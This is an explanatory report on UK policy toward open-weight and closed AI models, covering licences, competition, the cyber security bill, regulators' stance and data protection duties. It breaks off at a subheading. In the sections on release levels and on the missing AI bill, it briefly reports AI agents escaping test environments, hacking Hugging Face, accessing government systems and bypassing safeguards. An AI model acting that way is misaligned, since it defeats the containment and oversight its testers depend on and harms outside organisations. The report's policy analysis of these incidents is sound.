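# How UK AI policy weighs open and closed models, diversity of providers and competition

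## What are open and closed models, and who makes the rules for them in Britain?

A foundation model is an AI system that a developer trains on a very large amount of data and that others can adapt to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. Training produces a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an app or a paid interface, and their models are called closed. Others put the weights online for anyone to download, and these models are usually called open or, more precisely, open-weight.

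The United Kingdom has no general law on AI. Its policy on open and closed models comes from ministers, a state institute that tests advanced models, and regulators whose duties on competition, consumer protection and personal data predate the technology. They have to weigh the risks of publishing a model's weights against the benefits. A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so a dangerous model stays in circulation. But published weights let a small firm or a university build on a model it could not have afforded to train, and they may give customers an alternative when a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a product.

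### From chips to product

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, describes how these models reach users in its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024). The supply chain begins with compute, the processing power needed to train a model. Most developers rented it from cloud companies, and firms told the CMA that the specialised chips were in short supply. Google instead trained its Gemini Ultra model on a large fleet of chips of its own design, spread over several data centres. Developers also need data, which they collect from the public web, license from publishers and websites, or generate artificially. The CMA knew of no single source that every developer must have, though it warned that some could become essential.

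Training turns compute and data into weights, often in more than one stage. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by applying more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts and rewards, to the earlier Kimi K3. The new model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and uses about 104 billion of them at a time.

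Someone then has to host the model, which means loading the weights onto chips and answering users' requests. The host can be the developer, a cloud marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers both open and closed models, or the users themselves if they have the weights. A business can adapt the model to its needs by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, or by connecting it to a store of documents that it draws on when it answers. The deployer is the firm that uses the model in a product or service. Small models can run without the cloud. Google designed Gemma 2B, for example, to run on the user's own device.

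Publishing weights opens only the middle of this chain. A firm that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still has to buy or rent the chips to run it, and the companies that supply those chips are often in the model business too. The CMA found Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple active at several levels of the chain. It also counted more than 90 partnerships since 2019 linking those five or the chip supplier Nvidia with firms that develop models, deploy them or make tools for developers. Most appeared not to involve a stake of half or more, so a partner can look independent while depending on a larger firm for money, compute or distribution.

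### The steps between closed and open

Firms that spoke to the CMA asked policymakers not to treat open and closed as a binary choice. The regulator reproduced a chart by Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher who proposed six levels of access in 2023, from fully closed to fully open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a university brief on Chinese models, also treats release as a matter of degree. Five levels are enough to separate the cases that come up in British policy.

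| Step | Example | What an outsider can inspect | What an outsider can change | Can an outsider run it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | An OpenAI model in an internal evaluation, summer 2026 | Only what the developer discloses | Nothing | No |
| Paid interface | Anthropic's Claude models | The answers to one's own requests | Instructions and connected documents; sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's terms | No |
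| Weights under a restrictive licence | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | The weights and the model's structure | The weights themselves | Yes, but large firms that sell access to models need a separate agreement |
| Weights under a free licence | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The weights and the model's structure | The weights themselves | Yes, and may sell access to it |
| Weights, code and data under free licences | The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models | The training data and method as well | Any part, including the data, before training again | Yes, and with enough compute could rebuild it |

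A company's internal use of a model can affect people outside the company. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports that agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts many of the world's published model weights. A rule that applied only on release would not have covered this incident.

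With a paid interface, the developer sees the traffic and can cut off a customer who misuses the model. The customer also depends on the developer to keep the model available. Businesses told the CMA that they might start with a closed model because it works off the shelf and later move to an open one, partly in case the developer retired the closed one.

Once a model's weights are public, its licence sets most of the rules for using it. Kimi K3's licence permits anyone to download, modify and use the model commercially, with one main exception. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the clause, which covers any licensee that runs a "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that sells other people access to models. If the licensee and its affiliates together take more than 20 million US dollars in any consecutive twelve months, the licensee must make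 a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The threshold applies to the whole group's revenue. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese article on the new licences, gives the example of a start-up that earns 19 million dollars a year, all of it from selling model access, and owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with revenue of ten billion could need an agreement as soon as it begins to offer K3. A company that uses the model only for its own internal work is exempt.

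Sources disagree about how much effect this clause has. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, a blog post on the release, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. But Huxiu points out that SiliconFlow, which it describes as China's largest independent supplier of model access, had revenue of only about 7.7 million dollars in 2025. Both can be right, because the clause covers the large clouds through which most businesses buy but not the small specialists.

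DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released V4-Pro under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence with no such threshold. Alibaba uses both approaches, with a free licence for its small Qwen3.8-27B and revenue conditions for its flagship Qwen3.8-Max. Developers also change how open their releases are over time. Moonshot offered K3 only through its own platform for part of July 2026 before it published the weights. The French company Mistral went the other way, publishing its first models in 2023 and putting newer ones under paid commercial licences in 2024. Openness therefore depends on the individual release, which would make it hard to define "open developers" in a rule.

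The right to run a model oneself is also less useful if the model is very large. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Interconnected describes the computing resources needed to run it as considerable. In practice, a hospital or a small firm will rent the model from a host, and because the weights are published, it can choose between hosts.

### Open-source and open-weight

In software, "open-source" has a settled meaning: the author publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone study, change and share it for any purpose. A model's weights fit this definition poorly, because people can run and retrain them but cannot tell from them what data the model was trained on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) therefore reserves "fully open-source" for models whose developers release code, training data and weights, and separates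 these from open-weight models. OLMo qualifies as fully open-source, while Kimi K3 falls short on both data and licence. Moonshot AI uses the term "open-weight" in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and Willison credits the company with having done the same for K3.

British documents use "open-source" more loosely. In 2024 the CMA illustrated the term with "non-commercial models with weights and training recipes available to users", although a free licence cannot ban commercial use. It listed OLMo alongside Google's Gemma and Mistral's Mixtral, whose makers did not release their training data, and it described a Microsoft model as having at first been open-source for research purposes only. The CMA also cited a Stanford count of 52 open-source models and 21 closed or limited ones among the releases of the preceding half-year. Because the term is used so loosely, the count shows that developers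 were publishing a lot of weights, but not that outsiders could examine how the 52 models were made.

The CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, later chose the term "open-access". *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025), written for the two regulators, defines a model as open-access if some or all of its key assets, which include architecture, code, weights and data, are available to anyone. Taken literally, this would include a model whose developer had published only its architecture. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, prefers "open weight". When a British official text uses "open-source" without mentioning training data, it is usually safer to read the term as open-weight.

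### Openness, diversity and competition

Policy papers often conflate three aims that call for different measures. Openness concerns what a developer releases, while diversity of providers concerns how many independent suppliers exist. Competition concerns whether those suppliers constrain one another, so that a firm loses customers if it raises its price or lets quality fall.

According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and this let it price Composer 2.5 at about a tenth of the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If that account is right, Moonshot's openness increased competition among coding tools but not the number of independent developers of large models. If ten more firms did what Cursor did, buyers would see ten more brands, but all of them would share whatever faults K2.5 has, and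 all would have to look elsewhere for an improved version if Moonshot stopped publishing its models.

The same gap appears in hosting. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. All seven were hosting a model from a single supplier, and most charged the same price. Competition could have pushed prices down to cost, or the hosts may not have been trying to undercut each other. We can't tell which from the price list alone.

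A free licence also does not guarantee that rivals will hold a developer's prices down. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek raised its own peak-hour price for V4-Pro by 350 per cent while leaving the weights free for any other host to offer. It attributes DeepSeek's ability to do this to its lower running costs. Developers of closed models can also compete hard. In 2023 and 2024, Google and Anthropic each released a closed model that they claimed could beat OpenAI's GPT-4.

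Diversity is perhaps the hardest of the three to measure, because counting models reveals little about how independent their providers are. In its 2024 report, the CMA put the number of known foundation models at more than 330 but still warned that a few established technology firms could come to shape the market. It also noted that many of the most capable open models came from some of the best-funded companies. One firm told the CMA that open-source development depends on large technology companies continuing to allow it.

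### Who does what in Britain

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led on AI until July 2026, when the new prime minister abolished it and divided its work among other departments. The old business department took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce there leads overall strategy. Online safety and telecoms went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In August, Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported that the MP Chi Onwurah was still asking ministers to confirm which teams had gone where.

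Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has a seat at the cabinet table. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he gave the open distribution of increasingly capable models as one reason why no country can protect itself alone. Ministers can propose bills, which Parliament must pass, and can make detailed regulations where an existing Act allows it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already gives them one such power over AI, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but Rough notes that they had not used it by mid-October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers are also considering AI measures for a cyber security bill now before Parliament.

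The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body with over 100 technical staff. It tests advanced models before and after release, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model or forbid a launch. It needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model in depth, or to examine any model before release. Once a model's weights are public, AISI can download them without the developer's help, but by then its findings come too late to stop the release.

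Regulators hold the binding powers over companies, under laws that Parliament did not write specifically for foundation models. The CMA can investigate mergers, enforce consumer law and, under a 2024 Act, set conduct rules for the most powerful digital firms. It has published six principles for AI markets, including diversity, and on its *AI Foundation Models* (2023) page it promises continued monitoring. The ICO's authority applies wherever an organisation processes personal data, whether or not the organisation publishes its model weights. The two regulators have said jointly that they favour neither open nor closed models.

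They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which also includes the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. The forum helps its members give consistent advice where their duties overlap, for example when a rival requests access to personal data that a developer has a duty to protect. It has no enforcement powers, so the individual regulators enforce their own rules.

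Select committees are groups of MPs or peers who question ministers, take evidence from companies and the public, and publish recommendations. Onwurah chairs the Commons committee that shadowed DSIT. A committee can embarrass a government into explaining itself, and by convention ministers reply to its reports, normally within two months. It cannot change the law or make the government accept its advice.

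## What has the government decided about frontier AI, and why is there no AI Act?

Since 2023 three prime ministers have considered binding rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and none has put them into law. The reason has changed with each government. Rishi Sunak's ministers thought it too early to legislate. Keir Starmer's ministers promised a bill and kept postponing it. Andy Burnham's business secretary now argues that a British law could lead to the country losing access to the models. Burnham's government is using a cyber security bill to seek a narrower power to deal with AI risks to essential services.

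### Principles without a statute

In March 2023 Sunak's government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which is a statement of policy that often precedes a bill. In this case ministers chose not to bring one. They gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work as intended, and the firms behind it should manage its risks throughout its life.
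- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when a firm is using AI and be able to find out how it reaches decisions.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for the system.
- Contestability and redress: people harmed by an AI decision should have a way to challenge it.

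The principles had no legal force. Ministers argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and would make it harder to respond as the technology changed. They expected to later require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but that duty would not have applied to developers.

This arrangement is easiest to apply when someone uses AI for a known purpose. The medicines regulator can assess a diagnostic tool, and the financial regulator can examine a bank's lending model. Both may use the same foundation model, but no regulator had responsibility for the foundation model itself. A developer that publishes its model's weights is even harder for these regulators to reach, since it may have no dealings with the hospital or the bank.

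Sunak's policy was to test the most capable models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments examine new models before release, and Britain set up what is now AISI to do this. Sunak opposed an early law, arguing that the state could not write sensible rules for something it did not yet understand. This argument for waiting gets weaker as the state learns more.

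His ministers accepted as much in February 2024, in their response to the consultation on the white paper. They expected every country to need legislation eventually, and they set out when Britain might impose binding duties on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. Existing safeguards and legal powers would have to be inadequate, and ministers would have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. They would also need a targeted measure that reduced the risk, and confidence that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

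By late 2026 there was much more evidence on whether those conditions had been met. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee under the Labour MP Liam Byrne, describes AI agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about a model's safety. On that evidence, the conditions about inadequate safeguards and unreliable voluntary measures look close to met. Only the condition about innovation is still in serious dispute, and the government's current argument against a law rests largely on it.

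### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two weeks after the vote, the new government set out its plans for the parliamentary session in the King's Speech. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make AISI independent of government.

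This narrow plan targeted a few firms that had mostly agreed to testing already, and it would have made it harder for them to withdraw. It was less clear how the plan would have treated a developer that released weights without showing them to anyone first, since such a developer has no testing agreement to convert into law.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, after a long fight with the House of Lords over developers' use of creative work as training data. Combining the two subjects meant that the safety measure, which had few direct opponents in Britain, would have to wait until the more contentious copyright dispute was settled.

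Starmer's government reportedly drafted a law on testing models before release and let it lapse. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, again included no AI bill. *Cyber security* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, records that ministers carried the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill over into the new session. When Burnham replaced Starmer in July, it was the bill already before Parliament most closely related to AI.

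### The turn to the cyber bill

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services such as energy, water and health to protect their computer systems. It was not written with foundation models in mind. UK Parliament's record of the bill, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), shows that ministers introduced it in November 2025 and MPs finished their line-by-line examination in February 2026. The bill passed the Commons on 16 June and reached the Lords the next day.

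Its main provision is a duty to report incidents. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a regulated organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty extends to significant incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. Data centres, digital service providers and managed service providers (firms that run other organisations' computer systems) would also have to tell customers who were likely to have been affected.

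In August peers were still unsure whether the cyber bill covered AI. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. She explained in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) that she wanted to find out whether the definition included large language models and chatbots. Peers often table such "probing" amendments to make a minister say how the government interprets a bill. At the start of September ministers were also considering going further, with powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026).

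Narayan, the AI minister, set out the new government's position at Imperial College London on 12 October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but mostly emphasised building the state's expertise. His model was the factory inspectorate of 1833. He argued that earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the inspectorate began to change that with just four inspectors. The comparison supports his case for expert institutions, but it fits less well with voluntary testing, because Parliament created the inspectors by statute and gave them a right to enter the mills, while AISI has no such right over developers.

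Narayan (2026) set out the practical measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software belonging to 18 departments, and the government would extend this work urgently. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department would plan how to respond when an AI agent causes serious harm. The government would also explore how British hardware expertise could help to verify what developers say about their systems. For the cyber bill, Narayan said the government was considering near-miss reporting, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigating AI incidents properly.

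Security companies mostly welcomed the announcement, with reservations about the detail. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, who said that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the rules defined an incident. She added that several breaches by AI agents had come to light only months later. A 24-hour deadline that starts when an organisation becomes aware of a breach does not help much if nobody notices the breach.

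### What the clause would let ministers do

The government tabled its AI clause in the Lords on 19 October and followed it with a factsheet on 3 November. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion article by Smith (2026), describes a much larger power that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused.

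These accounts do not necessarily conflict. An investigator trying to learn why an agent broke into a hospital's network may well need the developer's records and access to the model, so ministers can need wide powers even for a modest purpose. For developers, it matters how closely the law ties the powers to that purpose, and much of that will be decided later. Telecompaper notes that ministers intend to consult industry and then make secondary legislation, which means detailed regulations under the Act. Parliament can usually approve or reject such regulations but cannot amend them. The regulations would have to settle questions like Baker's about coverage and definitions.

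The timing limited scrutiny. Smith complains that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Monday 26 October as the only real chance to examine it. The parliamentary record partly supports her. MPs had finished their detailed examination eight months earlier, and the Lords committee that checks the powers a bill gives to ministers had reported on 21 July, three months before the clause appeared. A consultation on the regulations could make up for some of this, but the limits of the power would already be law by then.

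Whether the clause covers a company that publishes open weights depends partly on another part of the bill, which would let regulators designate "critical suppliers", firms that an essential service relies on. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, gives the government's examples, which include companies that supply diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. Smith argues that if an energy company used a product built on an open-weight model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

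That is possible, but the test for a critical supplier fits open-weight developers poorly. In the bill as introduced, a critical supplier had to supply goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and rely on network and information systems to do so. A closed developer that sells an energy company access to its model can plainly meet this test. If the developer's servers fail, whatever the energy company was using them for stops too. An energy company that has downloaded an open-weight model runs its own copy, which would keep working if the developer's systems went down or the developer went out of business. The company may have no contract with the developer, and it is doubtful that putting a file online for everyone counts as supplying that company "directly".

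Regulations under the new clause could cover publishers of weights by another route, but ministers could still do less about an open model than a closed one. They could ask a publisher for test results or details of how it trained the model. A cooperative publisher might release a corrected version, though the old copies would stay in use. A Chinese developer with no British customers would have little to lose by ignoring the request. In practice, the burden would probably fall on the energy company and any cloud provider that hosts the model for it, because British regulators can reach both.

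The clause also falls well short of a frontier AI law. A month after the government tabled it, the Commons committee published a report that still found ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment. The committee's proposals include a regulator, and some parliamentarians want to ban superintelligent AI.

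By early December the bill was close to becoming law. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that peers were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. At this stage a bill passes between the houses until they agree on the text, and they can reopen only the points still in dispute.

### Would a British law cost access to the models?

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC why he opposed going further. The question had become more pressing in the preceding days. AISI's two directors had addressed the prime minister publicly in a letter of 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds did not object to testing, but he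 thought it would be counter-productive to make independent testing before release a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports his reasoning, which comes down to three premises:

1. Companies outside Britain make the frontier models.
2. If Britain imposed a legal duty on those companies, it could lose access to their models.
3. That loss would do more harm than the duty would prevent.

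Reynolds concluded that no country could pass such a law on its own. He said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

#### Where the models come from

The premise about foreign developers is largely right. Byrne's committee, which wants legislation, agrees that firms based in the United States and China develop most frontier models, open and closed, and that these firms are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, although its parent company is American.

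But Britain can regulate products made abroad. It sets safety standards for imported cars and medicines, and its data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain. The cyber bill also covers providers that serve the United Kingdom wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith, and Smith says the AI clause extends to developers anywhere in the world. So Reynolds's phrase about having "no one to regulate" goes too far. American developers have British customers, offices and revenue, though it is harder to know whether they would give those up rather than comply.

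#### Whether developers would stay away

The best figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which compared model release dates across markets. Smith cites its finding that, relative to the United States, developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the European Union and 7 per cent in the United Kingdom. She presents this as proof that regulation is already reducing Britain's access to models.

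The figures can also support a different conclusion. Britain had no AI statute, yet 7 per cent of releases still arrived late or not at all, so much of the delay must have other causes, such as data protection law or a company's decision to launch at home first. The EU had an AI Act, strict competition rules for large platforms and active data protection authorities, and its rate was four percentage points higher. If Britain copied all of that and developers reacted as they have in Europe, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages count a minor update the same as a major new model and a week's delay the same as a permanent absence. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so developers might be quicker to skip it.

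Individual cases help explain why companies hold products back. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator said it had not received enough information. Britain's data protection law was then almost identical to the EU's. Google seems to have expected the regulators to act differently, which suggests that the wording of a law may matter less than how officials apply it.

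Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached iPhones there in April 2025. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option for cloud storage from British users after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. The British case is more troubling for supporters of an AI law, because it shows that a very large company was willing to give British customers a worse product than others received in response to a purely British demand.

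Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its models that handle images as well as text in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published the weights of Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for those models gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there, though Europeans could still use products that others had built on them. A determined European could easily have obtained the files, but a law-abiding European company could not safely build on them. A country can therefore lose lawful access to an open-weight model even when people there can still obtain the weights.

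These disputes concerned personal data, competition and encryption, not compulsory safety testing, and compliance would have required a company to change its product or how it used data. A closer comparison is the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which since August 2025 have required developers of the most capable models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, while Meta refused. A similar British duty would require little more of companies that already do this for Europe. A duty to let a state body test every frontier model before release would go further than the EU's rules, so the European experience is a weaker guide to it.

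Officials also fear that AISI could lose its own early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. Developers grant early access voluntarily, and they could withdraw it much more easily than they could leave the British market.

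Yet Britain has already lost this access once without passing any law. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, and that AISI resumed its tests only in October, starting with models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the episode may also provide the best argument for Reynolds's position. If British law had required an AISI test before any frontier model went on sale, and Washington had forbidden the test, American developers could not have lawfully launched in Britain, even if they were willing to comply. Such a law would need an exception for this situation.

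#### Whether the loss would outweigh the gain

Losing access to frontier models could harm Britain, above all in cyber security. Departments found 1,352 flaws with AI, and such work would be slower with older tools. Smith adds that in October researchers used OpenAI's tools to discover a serious vulnerability in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. An attacker with a newer model than the defender has an advantage, and attackers would not obey a British restriction.

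The committee cites estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise annual growth in labour productivity across the British economy by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over a decade. The committee puts the upper end at £38 billion of extra output a year. These estimates cover the benefit of using AI at all, so they don't measure what Britain would lose if the latest model arrived three months late, or if one developer stayed away while its competitors did not. In the meantime, businesses could keep using existing models, including any whose weights they had already downloaded.

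The benefit of a legal duty is just as hard to measure, because it has to be compared with what voluntary testing already achieves, which is not negligible. With OpenAI's cooperation, AISI recently found that two OpenAI models could break its hardest simulated network, which is the kind of result a testing law would be meant to produce. A duty would matter most when a company refused to cooperate, or when it received a bad result and wanted to launch anyway. Such cases may be rare, but they could be the most dangerous. Reynolds's conclusion holds only if the expected harm from them is smaller than the expected harm from lost access, and neither he nor his critics have convincingly estimated either.

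Reynolds's argument is strongest against a rule that bars a model from sale until a British body has tested it, because such a rule can delay every launch. It is much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which applies after launch and which his own government is preparing through the cyber bill. If Smith is right that the clause would let ministers order developers to test their models, the government is asking Parliament for the discretion to require what Reynolds says would be counter-productive as a general duty. Ministers could reply that a power held in reserve does not delay a launch, though developers might still wonder when ministers would use it.

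#### Byrne's reply

According to Constantin's summary, Liam Byrne responds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers the point about foreign developers, because Parliament can decide what a laboratory in California must do before selling to British customers without having authority over the laboratory itself. It does not resolve the worry about access, since a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Byrne has to rely on the British market being valuable enough for companies to accept the terms, and the European figures suggest that for most releases it would be.

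His reply also works better for closed models than for open ones. Parliament can impose conditions on the seller when a business pays for access to Claude or Gemini, but there is no seller when a business downloads DeepSeek's weights for free. Parliament could set terms for the cloud companies that charge to host such a model and for the firms that build it into their products, but the developer could keep publishing the weights. A law confined to sales would then impose its heaviest duties on the companies that already let AISI test their models, and might give some customers a reason to switch to models that nobody in Britain had tested before release.

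## Do UK regulators favour open or closed models?

UK regulators officially favour neither. On 25 March 2025 the CMA and the ICO published a joint article by two of their executive directors, Will Hayter and Stephen Almond, because some businesses thought the regulators preferred certain ways of releasing a model. Hayter and Almond wrote that every kind of release has benefits and risks, and that each firm should choose what suits its situation. The regulators neither endorse nor oppose a release method as long as the developer meets all its legal duties, but some data protection duties are harder to meet once a developer has given its model away.

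### The joint position

Almond and Hayter wrote that existing data protection, competition and consumer law can support both open and closed models. They wanted both on the market to give businesses more choice. They also thought openness helps protect consumers. A shop that sells through a chatbot must not mislead its customers, and it is more likely to know where the underlying model goes wrong if outsiders have examined it.

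UK regulators expect different safeguards from developers of open and closed models. A closed developer that trained its model on personal data can rely on technical controls on its interface, but it must tell its customers enough about the model, the training data and the risks for them to meet their own legal duties. An open developer must build in protections before release, and may also use a licence to bind the people who download the model. If it relies on the licence, it must show that the terms include data protection safeguards and that these work in practice. This is difficult because the developer usually cannot see what licensees are doing.

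Almond and Hayter also said in the article that they would be concerned if a business read data protection law too strictly in order to keep personal data from its competitors, a warning that matters more to large closed firms. Developers may have good privacy reasons for not sharing their assets, but they can also use privacy as an excuse.

The two directors promised to update their position if their views changed. Parliament later passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, in June 2025, without separate rules for open and closed models. In the same month, the ICO said it would prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The code could settle what developers of open models have to prove about their licences.

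### Who is responsible for the personal data?

The reasoning behind the joint article comes from five consultations on generative AI that the ICO ran in 2024. The last, *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, dealt with who is responsible when several firms handle the same model. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, joint controllers make those decisions together, and a processor only follows a controller's instructions. A firm's role depends on the control it actually has, even if the contract assigns it a different one.

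A developer that chooses its own training data is the controller for training, however it later releases the model. After release, who counts as a controller depends on access to the model. Someone who downloads a model, changes it and runs it on their own computers for their own purposes is likely to be a separate controller. A business that pays for access to a closed model usually cannot see or change the developer's decisions, so the ICO thought it and the developer would often be joint controllers.

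Closed developers objected to this, and most of the technology companies and trade bodies that replied argued that a developer was merely a processor once a customer was using its model. The ICO (2024) kept its view in its December response to the consultations. It added that a developer that uses customers' data to improve its own model is a controller for that use, even if the customers also benefit. On this point, the ICO's analysis gives closed developers more continuing responsibility than open ones.

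Other respondents doubted that responsibility should be divided according to whether a model is open or closed. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, cautioned the ICO against starting from the assumption that open models involve separate controllers and closed models involve joint ones. The law firm Cripps argued in *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?* that businesses are likely to understand and control little of the models they use, whether open or closed. That seems right for many small businesses. A dentist who runs an open-weight model on an office computer has the files, but probably knows no more about the training data than one who pays for ChatGPT.

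If a model's weights contain personal data, releasing them openly is itself a use of that data, so the release must also be fair, lawful and transparent. The ICO considers that weights can contain personal data, because a model may hold its training data in a form that people can retrieve. It accepted that researchers still needed to establish when this happens.

The ICO's concerns included that a release cannot be reversed, that people could lose track of who was using their data, and that users could strip out a model's security measures. It told developers to erase or anonymise personal data before publication. If they cannot do so effectively, they should reduce the risk through "structured access", which means limiting how others use the model, for example by offering it through an interface. This comes close to advising developers not to publish the weights of a model whose personal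 data cannot be removed.

### How the duties apply to a twelve-person firm

Imagine a firm of twelve people that wants to build a model to answer questions about planning permission. It collects text from council websites and local newspapers, some of which names residents who objected to building projects. There is no exemption for small firms or for AI, and it makes no difference that the firm has no interest in the residents. Before training, it has four main tasks, whichever way it intends to release the model:

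1. It needs a legal ground for using the data. For text collected from the web, the ICO considers "legitimate interests" the only realistic one. The firm must have a specific purpose, show that it needs this data to achieve it, and check that the residents' interests do not outweigh its own. It should be able to explain, for instance, why it could not license articles from the newspapers instead.
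2. It has to assess the risks in writing. The ICO treats this kind of training as high-risk on two counts, because the technology is new and the people concerned are usually unaware of what is happening.
3. It has to tell people what it has collected and where from, or justify an exemption. The ICO found that many developers were failing to do this.
4. It has to build protections into the project from the start, which the law calls data protection by design. In practice the firm might remove names and addresses it doesn't need, record the source of each document so that it can find a person's data later, and test whether the trained model repeats private details.

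A developer's release plans already affect how it can justify training a model. Woollacott's *Generative AI training in the crosshairs as ICO set to examine legality* reports that, according to the ICO, weighing the developer's interests against those of residents could depend on whether the developer runs the model itself, offers it through an interface or hands it over to others. A developer that plans to sell access can count its future monitoring as a protection for residents, but one that plans to publish the weights has to justify the training without knowing who will use the model or for what.

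#### If it sells access

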